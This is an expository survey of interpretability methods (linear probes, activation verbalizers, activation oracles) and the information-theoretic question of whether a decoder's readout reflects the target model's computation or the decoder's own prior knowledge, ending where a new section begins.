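# Whether expressive decoders reveal a model's cognition or supply their own content

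## Decoders, activations and where the content of a readout can come from

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps. Each intermediate step produces lists of numbers, called activations, that a person can't interpret just by looking at them. A decoder is any system that turns activations into something people can read, such as a label, a sentence or an image. Researchers use decoders to find out what a network represents as it works. Some also hope that decoders will reveal things missing from the network's ordinary output, such as a goal it picked up in training.

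Early decoders were small classifiers that each answered one question. Many of today's are whole language models, which store many facts in their weights and have a strong tendency to write plausible prose. Such a decoder can produce a detailed, fluent and even correct sentence from an activation that holds very little information. Readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether the detail came from the network under study or from the decoder.

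### What a decoder reads

Most work on this problem concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information to each vector from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step adds the result of computation on that vector alone. Finally, the model turns the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The *target model* is the network whose internal state someone wants to read, and an *activation* is the vector it computes at one layer and one position.

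Both steps add to an existing vector, so an activation halfway up the stack is probably a mixture. A decoder that reads it receives traces of the token and its neighbours, together with whatever the target model has computed about them so far.

The oldest kind of decoder is the *probe*, a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict one chosen property from activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) defines a target model f that maps an input x to an output, with f_l(x) as its activation at layer l, and a probe g that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The property can be unrelated to the target model's task. For example, the model might judge the sentiment of a text while the probe predicts whether each word is a noun or a verb. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and picks the label with the highest score from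 a fixed list.

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives activations and describes them or answers questions about them. One recent variety, the natural language autoencoder, adds a second network that rebuilds the activation from the description. *Image generators* are the remaining family. They produce a picture guided by an activation or by a set of features that another model predicts from it.

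Researchers had good reasons to move from probes to larger decoders. A probe needs labelled data for every property, and the researcher must know the possible labels in advance. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid both limits, and noted that a language model can also capture relations too complex for a linear probe. In a post on its own verbalizers, the AI company Anthropic says it hopes they can serve as probes "on demand", where a researcher only has to write down the property of interest.

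The *decoder's prior* grows with this flexibility. The prior is what the decoder would output, and how strongly, before it receives any activation. Even a linear probe has one. When the activations carry no information about the property, the probe tends to return the most common label in its training data. A language model's prior is much broader. It covers kings, currencies and film plots, and how sentences about them usually continue. The worry that a decoder supplies its own content predates verbalizers. According to Belinkov, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema warned in 2018 that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses.

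### How a verbalizer receives an activation

A language model normally takes in tokens, so a researcher who wants it to take in an activation has to put the activation where a token's vector would be. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from early 2024, do this without any training. The procedure of Ghandeharioun and colleagues has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and store the activation at the layer and position of interest.
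2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder token, such as "x" or "?".
3. Run the decoder on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, then overwrite the placeholder's vector with the stored activation.
4. Let the decoder compute its remaining layers and generate text.

The decoder is often a second run of the target model. If it is a different model, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) first converts the activation into the decoder's format.

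The second prompt steers the decoder's output. One version reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", whose repetition leads the decoder to print the token most closely tied to the activation. Another reads "The largest city in x". If an activation from the words "United States" replaces "x", the decoder should mention New York City. When scoring prompts of this latter kind, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a fact as extracted if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer. This rule is generous because it gives the decoder as many attempts as it has layers.

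Their most vivid illustration uses a prompt with three examples of a name and a short description, followed by the placeholder. They applied it to the final token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a small open model. Activations from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom", and the fourth layer produced a title for female sovereigns and queens consort. By the sixth layer, the decoder named Diana and gave the years 1961–1997, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. This sequence suggests that the target model assembles the name over several layers. It is much less clear whether the sixth-layer activation contains the dates and the humanitarian work, because a model that receives only the identity "Diana" can supply the rest from memory. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, so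 the method cannot guarantee that the activation stored everything in the readout.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert the activation into a request to repeat or summarise a message. Their usual prompt has five placeholders, which they overwrite at layer 3, and it ends with the first words of a reply ("Sure, I'll summarize your message:") so that the decoder only has to continue. They found that it often continued too far. An activation might yield "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" when it held Mount Everest alone and the rest followed from ordinary text generation. They therefore give each word of the readout a relevancy score:

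P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If "tourist" is about as likely after "Mount Everest is a popular" without the activation as with it, the score is near zero and the decoder's habits explain the word. A high score is harder to interpret. If a readout begins "A mountain in", an activation that encodes only the identity Everest will still raise the probability of "Nepal", because the decoder's later layers can look up the country. We therefore can't tell from the score whether the activation encoded a fact or only prompted the decoder to recall it.

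Both methods also give a language model a kind of input it was not trained on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this as a key limitation of Patchscopes. The inserted vector can push the decoder outside its normal range of internal states, where part of the content may be distorted or lost. The obvious remedy is to train the decoder on such inputs.

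Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train a decoder on triples of an activation, a question and an answer. For each triple, they give the target model an instruction, for instance to evoke a sense of triumphant hubris in its next reply, and record the activations. In this example, the question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. An off-the-shelf commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers. The decoder receives activations from many positions together, at its lowest layer, and training adjusts its weights so that its answers match the correct ones. A decoder that receives the activations over the instruction itself could read the instruction back, so for part of the training Pan and colleagues withhold those activations and supply only the ones from the conversation that follows. They also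 acknowledge that the decoder draws on its language prior and may hallucinate.

Activation oracles take the same idea further. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark per activation. After the decoder's second layer they add each activation to the vector of its placeholder, rescaled as follows:

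new vector = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's own vector, v is the activation, and ‖ ‖ denotes a vector's length. The rescaling lets one decoder accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations. It also discards the activation's length, so the decoder receives only its direction.

Karvonen and colleagues train a decoder on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. For the rest, which need no labels, the decoder receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them. The trained decoder answers free-form questions without new training for each one. Karvonen and colleagues report that it frequently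 guesses wrong and often answers even when its confidence is low, because nothing in its training taught it to express doubt.

The correct answers in this training come from the instruction, the dataset's label or the neighbouring words, all of which are text. A correct answer lowers the training loss equally whether the decoder reads it from the activation or guesses it from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes both the LatentQA data and the task of predicting neighbouring text. It proposes partial fixes, including better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text written by the target model itself, and a stronger injection.

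### Four sources of a correct readout

When a verbalizer's readout turns out to be correct, its content can have come from any of these places:

1. The target model computed it. Karvonen and colleagues try their oracle on models that play a guessing game, where the model gives hints for a secret word such as "moon" and never states it. The word is nowhere in the prompt, so a decoder cannot copy it from there.
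2. The input text is still legible in the activation. The decoder can reconstruct the text, wholly or in part, and answer from the reconstruction as any reader would. This is *text inversion*.
3. The decoder's prior supplied it. The decoder recalled a fact from its own weights or fell back on the likeliest answer.
4. The question gave it away. "Which king lost the war?" already contains a king, a war and a defeat.

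The fourth source is the wording of the decoder's prompt, which can determine whether a readout succeeds. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, that inserted averaged activations from scientific documents into two prompts. When the prompt asked for the document's specific topic in a sentence, the decoder replied that the document was empty. The other prompt began "The following is a scientific abstract." and left the decoder to continue, and the continuation carried information about the topic. That opening sentence also sets the genre, so a readout that sounds like a scientific abstract is no evidence that the activation came from one.

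Only the first source can supply privileged information, which *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes as information that an observer can get from the target model's internal state but not through ordinary prompting. The paper gives the example of a text about a person named Alice and a readout that gives her country of origin. The target model may have retrieved the country, in which case the readout conveys something about its internals. Or the decoder may have recovered only the name and answered from its own knowledge about Alice. In much of this research the decoder starts out as a copy of the target model, so both hold the same facts about Alice and the readout would name the same country either way.

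A single sentence of a readout can also combine content from the target model and the decoder. Anthropic describes a target model that has registered various properties of a user but has not combined them into a prediction that the user is Irish. An oracle trained on user demographics might make that prediction itself, in which case the conclusion would come from the decoder even though every clue came from the target model. In the worst case, Anthropic adds, oracles might *confabulate*, that is, make fluent and specific claims that are false of what they decoded.

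### Four kings

To see how well a decoder can do using only its prior, suppose that the target model processes a text about one of a dynasty's four kings, and the decoder has to name him. The first king is famous, and the decoder's prior gives him a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. Suppose also that the prior is accurate, so 70% of texts about this dynasty concern the first king.

If the activation carries only the topic, in this case the dynasty, the decoder does best by always naming the first king, which is right 70% of the time. A random pick would be right 25% of the time, so the decoder's score would look impressive in a results table even though the activation gave it no evidence about which king was correct.

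Now let the activation carry some real evidence. Say that an activation like this one is five times as probable when the text concerns the second king as when it concerns any of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the relative likelihood of the evidence and divides by the total, which here is 1.4:

| King | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
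| First | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The decoder still names the first king in the same words, although the evidence has more than tripled the second king's probability. The readout would change only if the evidence favoured the second king by more than 7 to 1, the ratio of the two priors. An activation that favoured the first king 5 to 1 would raise his probability to 0.92 and produce the same readout.

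Chen and colleagues' relevancy score is 0.36 − 0.10 = +0.26 for the second king and 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 for the first. The decoder therefore prints the first king's name even though the activation makes that name less likely. A different decoder, with a flat prior of 0.25 for each king, would give the second king a posterior of 0.625 and name him, although the target model would be unchanged.

Real verbalizers do not carry out this calculation explicitly, and nobody can write down their priors as four numbers. But training a model to predict answers rewards it for weighing evidence against base rates in roughly this way. A single best answer doesn't show that weighing, whereas repeated sampling or inspecting the answer probabilities would show that the second king had become more likely.

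### What a readout may be evidence for

People take good readouts to support at least four different claims. The weakest is that the information is *present*, meaning that the activation varies with the fact in question, so an ideal observer could learn something about the fact from it. In information-theoretic terms, which Belinkov applies to probes, the mutual information between activation and property is above zero. Presence is only loosely connected to accuracy, as the four kings show. In the first case, the king's identity is absent from the activation, yet the readout is right 70% of the time. In the second, the evidence is present, but the readout never mentions the second king.

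A somewhat stronger claim is that the information is easy to *extract*, meaning that a decoder of limited power can recover it. This is stronger because an activation that preserves the words of a text already contains, in the weak sense, everything a clever reader could deduce from them. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is merely "computable from" an activation and one that is "encoded in" it. They also caution that low accuracy from a probe does not prove that a property is missing, since the probe may have been too weak to find it.

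Both claims can be true even if the target model never uses the information. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately from the target model, and the probe's success doesn't show whether the property affects the target model's predictions. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

A further claim is that the decoder's sentence *describes* the information, meaning that the sentence is true of the activation and gets its content from it. This is barely an issue with a probe, because its output is one label from a list the researcher wrote. But a verbalizer's sentence makes several assertions, and each may have a different origin. In the Diana readout, the case for counting the name as a description of the activation is much stronger than the case for the dates.

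Saying that a readout "reveals the model's cognition" means that the target model uses the content in its own processing and that the readout reports the content because it was there. The content must therefore be present in the activations, because a model cannot use information its activations do not carry. It need not be easy to extract, since the target model could rely on information in a form too complex for any simple probe to recover.

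Some purposes require only a weaker claim. In the example of Anthropic's Irish user, a company that wants to know whether its stored activations leak customers' nationalities needs to establish only extractability. If the oracle reliably gives the correct answer, the activations leak that information, whether the target model or the oracle drew the inference. A researcher who reports that the target model believed the user was Irish needs more evidence than the oracle's correct answer.

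## Theory: decoder capacity and the information in a representation

When a decoder finds a property in an activation, the decoder may have computed part of it. Many researchers therefore keep their probes simple. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, so if it succeeds, the activation must already represent the property in a nearly explicit form. Other researchers argue that anyone who wants to know what an activation contains should use the strongest decoder available, because a simple probe may miss information that is there.

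Most of the theory behind this dispute comes from work in 2020 and 2021 on probes for grammar. Its definitions also apply to verbalizers, but some of its guarantees don't.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as the estimation of mutual information. Let Y be the property, for example a word's part of speech, and h the activation. The entropy H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures in bits how uncertain Y is before anyone looks at h, and H(Y | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

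I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a probe has to stand in for them. The probe gives each label a probability, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ (probability of the correct label) on new data. No predictor can do better on average than one that knows the true probabilities, so the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y | h). It follows that

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

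Every probe underestimates the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, and the best-performing probe comes closest. A researcher who defines probing as estimating this quantity should pick the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however large the probe is. Hewitt and Liang asked in 2019 whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or whether the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because mutual information does not distinguish between the two.

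The bound does protect against one kind of error. A strong decoder can easily use base rates to raise its accuracy, but it can't use them to raise the estimated mutual information. The earlier decoder that always names the most famous of four kings is right 70% of the time. With priors of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H(Y) is 1.36 bits. If the decoder reports those priors whatever the activation, its cross-entropy is also 1.36 bits, so the estimated information is zero.

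The trouble comes from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function c,

I(Y; c(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Processing a text X can lose information about a property Y, such as its grammar, but can't add any. A network computes its activations h from the text, so they contain no more information about Y than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that they also contain no less. They assume that BERT, an early transformer language model, gives every word in every sentence a different vector. This is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though it ignores the limited precision of real computers. Under that assumption, some function could in principle recover the whole sentence from the vector. That function can't add information about Y either, so I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; h), and the two quantities are equal. The activation therefore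 contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and this follows without training a probe.

The same argument applies beyond grammar, for example to a plan that a model forms at some middle layer. If the model's weights are fixed and it runs deterministically, the plan is a function of the input text, so the text carries full information about it. An observer with a copy of the weights and unlimited computing power could work out the plan from the text. By this measure, privileged information about a fixed model can't exist. An exception is a property that differs between models, such as a secret word that a developer has trained into one copy of a model. That information is in the weights, and an activation can carry it even when the text does not.

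### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues suggest comparing the activation with a deliberately impoverished version of itself. A *control function* c maps the activation to something simpler. Their versions discard the sentence and keep only the word, which they then represent with a fixed vector. The *gain* is what this simplification throws away:

gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)) = H(Y | c(h)) − H(Y | h)

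They estimated the gain for part-of-speech labels in eleven languages, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. In English, the labels start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Probes on BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, while probes on fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, left 0.39. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages.

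The estimated gain in Turkish was −0.13 bits, although a true gain cannot be negative. The estimate is the difference between two probes' cross-entropies, so its error is the difference between the probes' errors. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that this error is small only if both probes fit their data about equally well. In Turkish, the probe evidently recovered the word's usual part of speech less well from BERT than from a fixed vector, even though BERT's activation should determine the word.

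This seems a serious problem for the strongest-probe position, because the best probes its proponents could train still measured how accessible the information was. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept the point. They add that with perfect probes, the gain would measure how much information a sentence adds about a word's grammar beyond the word itself, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT. They recommend that future work define *ease of extraction* rigorously.

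### Information for a limited decoder

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. Their motivating case is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, yet they are useless to anyone who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of functions that an observer is able to use. Each function takes either an input or no input and returns a probability for every possible answer. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any member achieves:

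H_V(Y | h) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[h](Y)

V-information is the drop in uncertainty when the observer receives the activation:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

V-information equals mutual information when the decoder family V contains every possible function, and it measures what a linear probe can extract when V contains only linear classifiers.

Suppose a layer's activation holds two numbers. The first is 1 if a sentence contains "not", and the second is 1 if its adjective is negative. All four combinations are equally common. A sentence is favourable if the two numbers match, as in "good" (0, 0) and "not bad" (1, 1), and unfavourable otherwise. The best a linear classifier can do is give each answer a probability of one half, which leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, because any weight that helps it tell "good" from "not good" hurts it on "bad" and "not bad".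 A probe with one hidden layer can compare the two numbers and remove that uncertainty entirely.

Now suppose the target model's next layer makes the comparison and stores the result as a third number. This computation creates usable information, raising the linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the third number only makes existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and also treats computation as a source of information.

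The example also shows how a probe can be too strong or too weak. If a researcher applies the stronger probe to the earlier layer, the probe computes a sentence's overall sentiment before the target model has done so. The probe draws this conclusion itself from information in the target model, just as with Anthropic's Irish user. A linear probe avoids that mistake, but a researcher using one would conclude that the earlier layer has no information about sentiment, even though the next layer computes sentiment from it. Causal analyses have a similar problem when they place no limit on the map between activations and hypothesised variables.

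Weak probes have missed real structure in practice. In the board game Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A transformer trained on lists of moves tracked these flips in a format that a linear probe could read only with the right labels. Garg (2026) re-examined the results in *How High Is 0.6?*. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty was right 74% of the time. Garg's own classifiers reached 80% from a record of who placed each disc, which ignores flips, so the probe gave no evidence that the model tracked them. When later researchers relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or empty, a linear probe reached 99%, against 81% for the simple record.

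Larger decoder families also need more data to estimate V-information accurately. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the family's ability to fit random noise. A complex family may overfit, while one that is too simple may be unable to express the relationship between the representation and the target.

V-information leaves the choice of V to the researcher. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) treats that choice as a hypothesis about how a network stores a property. If the researcher wants to know what the target model itself could use, a sensible V would contain roughly the functions that the model's later layers can compute, which go beyond linear maps but fall far short of all possible functions.

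### Charging the decoder for what it learns

V-information depends on the best function in the family, however hard that function is to find. *Minimum description length* probing takes that difficulty into account. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has a dataset of activations and labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, but Bob doesn't have her trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it count too.

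In the *online code* Alice never sends the probe. She sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and S blocks, where the i-th block ends at label tᵢ, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

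Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Suppose there are 80 words and four possible labels, so an uncompressed label takes 2 bits. One representation has a clear structure that a probe can learn from a few examples, while with the other the probe has to memorise words one at a time.

| Labels sent | Examples the probe has trained on | Clear structure | Memorising |
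|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 10 × 2.00 = 20 bits | 10 × 2.00 = 20 bits |
| 11–20 | 10 | 10 × 1.00 = 10 bits | 10 × 2.00 = 20 bits |
| 21–40 | 20 | 20 × 0.50 = 10 bits | 20 × 1.50 = 30 bits |
| 41–80 | 40 | 40 × 0.25 = 10 bits | 40 × 0.75 = 30 bits |
| Total | | 50 bits | 100 bits |

Suppose that after training on all 80 words, both probes need 0.25 bits per label and are equally accurate. Accuracy would then not distinguish the representations, even though one online code is twice as long as the other. Voita and Titov interpret the difference between the length of the online code and the number of bits the final probe needs to encode the labels as the description length of the model. The final probe would need 80 × 0.25 = 20 bits, so the model takes 30 bits to describe in the structured case and 80 in the other.

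Their experiments with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, give an even starker example. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, a probe predicted real part-of-speech labels with 93.7% accuracy and random control-task labels with 96.3%. By accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode the random labels better than parts of speech. The online code gave the opposite, more sensible ranking, with a description length of 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, the accuracy comparison at this layer was misleading in eight, while description length ranked the tasks correctly in all ten.

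Voita and Titov also use a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. The number of bits this takes depends on a prior over weights that she and Bob have agreed in advance. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, object that a researcher can always choose that prior to favour certain probes.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues propose evaluating each representation with probes of varying complexity rather than looking for a single right level. They train many probes, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve, the *Pareto frontier*, that shows how much accuracy improves as complexity increases. The area under the curve is a summary score called the hypervolume.

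Some researchers measure the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix or the sum of its singular values, a measure of the matrix's size. For neural-network probes, they shuffle the training labels and record how many the probe can memorise.

The curves show that simplicity is no safer a criterion than accuracy. If a researcher considers only very simple probes, the best representation for part-of-speech labelling is one that gives only the word's identity. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, this representation and fastText both beat BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the size of the weight matrix. The task explains this result, because giving each English word its usual label is already right 86% of the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that word identity carries more grammatical information than BERT's representations.

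The representations' curves were further apart on a harder task, in which probes had to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends. BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identity. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. This task requires information about the whole sentence, which a fixed word vector lacks. How much a decoder's strength matters therefore depends partly on how much of the answer it can work out without the representation.

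### What the activation adds

Conditional probing addresses that dependence directly. Let B be a baseline, such as the input text or some simple summary of it. Hewitt and colleagues define the activation's contribution as the further drop in uncertainty for a decoder that already has B:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

In practice, they train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activation and another on B joined to a string of zeros, then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. The more common method, which they call baselined probing, trains one probe on the activation alone and another on the baseline alone. That comparison gives an activation a lower score for lacking information that the baseline already supplies.

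Three invented cases, each with four equally likely answers, show what the formula separates. In the first, the text describes Alice, and the question is which country she is from. In the second, four copies of a model are each trained on a different secret word, and the question is which word a given copy was trained on. In the third, half of the answer is in the text and the other half is only in the activation. Every number is in bits.

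| Case | H_V with no input | H_V given B | H_V given h | H_V given B and h | Baselined difference | Conditional V-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's country | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Secret word | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Split answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

A decoder that receives only the activation removes 1.4 bits of uncertainty about Alice's country, but a reader of the text could remove 1.5 bits, and the activation adds only 0.1 more. The text gives no information about the secret word, so all 1.7 bits come from the activation. In the split case, baselined probing shows no difference, even though the activation supplies half of the answer.

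With an unlimited decoder, the 0.1 bits in the first row would fall to zero. The target model computed h from B, so a decoder that could repeat that computation would gain nothing from h. A limited decoder gains only the results of computation that it could not do itself. Even an unlimited decoder would still gain information about the secret word from h, because the word varies between the four copies and the text doesn't determine it.

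If the decoder reads text badly, H_V(Y | B) stays high, and the activation gets credit for information that a better reader could have found in the text. For example, a linear probe on word counts may fail to infer Alice's country from a paragraph that makes it obvious to any person. The cautious choice is therefore a strong reader of the text when claiming that an activation reveals more than its text, but a weak reader of the activation when claiming that the target model has already computed a property.

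Hewitt and colleagues use fixed word vectors as the baseline in their experiments. With baselined probing, they measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in ELMo's first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 in the second, which suggested that the information fades. With conditional probing, they measured 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information about the word itself, which the baseline could supply.

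A conditional gain still needs a scale, because it can be small when there was little to gain. Garg places each probe score between a *floor*, the score attainable from a chosen set of simple inputs, and a *ceiling*, the score attainable from the full input. The space between them is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

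Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ. A probe for that quantity explained 64% of its variance on familiar data and 34% on noisier data. The noisier data also contained less information about the quantity, so the most that could be explained fell from 76% to 40%. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of what was available, 84% on the familiar data and 85% on the noisier data. Without the correction, conditional probing would have suggested that the representation got worse, because the measured gain roughly halved.

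The floor, meaning the score attainable without the activations, matters just as much. Garg applied the method to scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Probes scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, while the simple inputs alone scored 0.60 and 0.13. The probes had recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom above these floors, so the two results were much closer than they looked. Garg also used surface features of the input text as the floor for published probes of language models, and found that some of their scores were largely attainable without the activations.

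### When the decoder already knows the world

The methods so far assume a decoder that has no prior knowledge and learns from labelled examples. A verbalizer already has a language model's knowledge, which changes the measurements in two ways.

The verbalizer's uncertainty is already low before it receives an activation. A decoder with no prior information about the four kings starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about which one a text concerns. A decoder with prior information about how famous each king is starts with 1.36 bits, so the activation can contribute at most 1.36 bits. Further hints in the prompt or surrounding text may leave little for the activation to add, even if the readout is accurate.

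Stored knowledge can also inflate V-information. Suppose an activation encodes only a person's identity, and Y is the person's year of birth. A language model trained on biographies can give the year for someone new to a linear probe, but the probe can't, because nothing in its training on a thousand other people connects that identity to a date. The V-information is close to zero for the probe and may be several bits for the language model. Both values are correct, since V-information is relative to a family of decoders. As with the dates in the Diana readout, though, the larger value isn't evidence that the target model had retrieved the year. Conditioning on the person's name would reduce that value to about zero.

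Keeping the number of trained parameters small does not prevent a decoder from supplying its own content. A frozen verbalizer controlled only through a prompt has no trained parameters. It also can't memorise shuffled labels, so it would count among the simplest decoders on that measure from *Pareto Probing*, despite the extensive knowledge it already contains. Description length has the same problem. If the sender and receiver both have the language model beforehand, they don't need to transmit its knowledge, and the code is short even if the activations contributed little.

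Restricting the decoder to a linear map may not help either. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) studies vision-language models, in which a language model receives vectors computed from an image. It treats the language model's next-token probabilities as the output of a classifier, then approximates the language model with a linear function. The result is a linear probe that a user can program by writing a prompt. It has the same form as the simplest probe in the literature, but the language model's weights determine which direction it reads for a given prompt. Linearity restricts how the probe combines the numbers in an activation, but it doesn't limit the knowledge used to choose the probe's weights.

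Frozen decoders also may not satisfy the definition of V-information. Xu and colleagues require every family of predictors to include the option of giving the same answer whatever the input. This condition, *optional ignorance*, guarantees that extra information never makes the best predictor worse. *Data Checklist* notes that models fine-tuned without any frozen parameters satisfy the definition. A frozen verbalizer may not, because an unfamiliar vector in its input can disrupt its answer whether or not the vector is informative. It might then perform worse with the activation than without it.

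An input can lower the probability of an individual correct answer even when the definition holds. *Pointwise V-information*, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses, is log₂ of the ratio between the correct answer's probability with the input and its probability without it. In the earlier example, an activation raised the second king's probability from 0.10 to 0.36. If he is the right answer, the contribution is 1.84 bits. If the first king is right, his probability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50 and the contribution is −0.49 bits, although the decoder still names him correctly. Chen and colleagues' relevancy score subtracts the same kind of probabilities instead of taking their ratio.

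A language model with broad knowledge can still miss information that a linear probe extracts. For predictive families that satisfy the definition, adding functions never increases the uncertainty, but a particular language model with fixed behavior need not contain the right linear probe among its functions. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) trained probes inside language models that receive input from other media. The probes detected non-text information, such as a speaker's identity, at well above chance even in the last layer, but the language models failed to use it.

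A mismatch in activation format may also make a verbalizer miss a fact, so its failure to mention one is weak evidence that the activation lacks it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compared verbalizers that read their own model's activations with verbalizers that read another model's. The first group usually did better, particularly at retrieving specific facts, and the paper attributes this to small mismatches between the two models' formats. The gap was smaller for general topics and sentiment-like labels.

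Pretrained decoders are used to measure how much information a representation holds. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains an adapter that converts the activation of a text's last token into inputs for a language model, which then tries to reconstruct the whole text. The overlap with the original is meant to measure how much of the text the activation retained. But a language model that recovers half of a familiar phrase can supply the other half itself, so the overlap also partly reflects how predictable the text was. Li and colleagues similarly caution that if a verbalizer performs as well without the activations, its explanations may be plausible but not faithful to the target model.

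Theory written specifically for pretrained decoders is more tentative. Denamganaï's (2026) draft *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* analyses verbalizers trained so that a second network can rebuild the activation from their text. Denamganaï describes this training as a game in which a speaker sends a message and a listener reconstructs one target. The score depends only on how close the reconstruction is, and the message never has to rule out a false description of the same activation. Denamganaï therefore conjectures that such descriptions will identify which activation they came from without separating true claims about it from similar false ones.

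An experiment on one released model fits the conjecture. The reconstructing network ranked an activation's own description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim falsified, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, over 35 cases with a standard error of 6.7 points. This is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment also depends on the verbalizer's original description being true, which is what a user would want to check.

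Still, the two results are easy to reconcile in terms of information. Each of Denamganaï's line-ups has nine descriptions, so picking one takes at most 3.2 bits, which a rough indication of the topic could provide. The remaining details in the description may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's prior, and success at the matching task doesn't show which.

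## Controls with random labels and untrained networks

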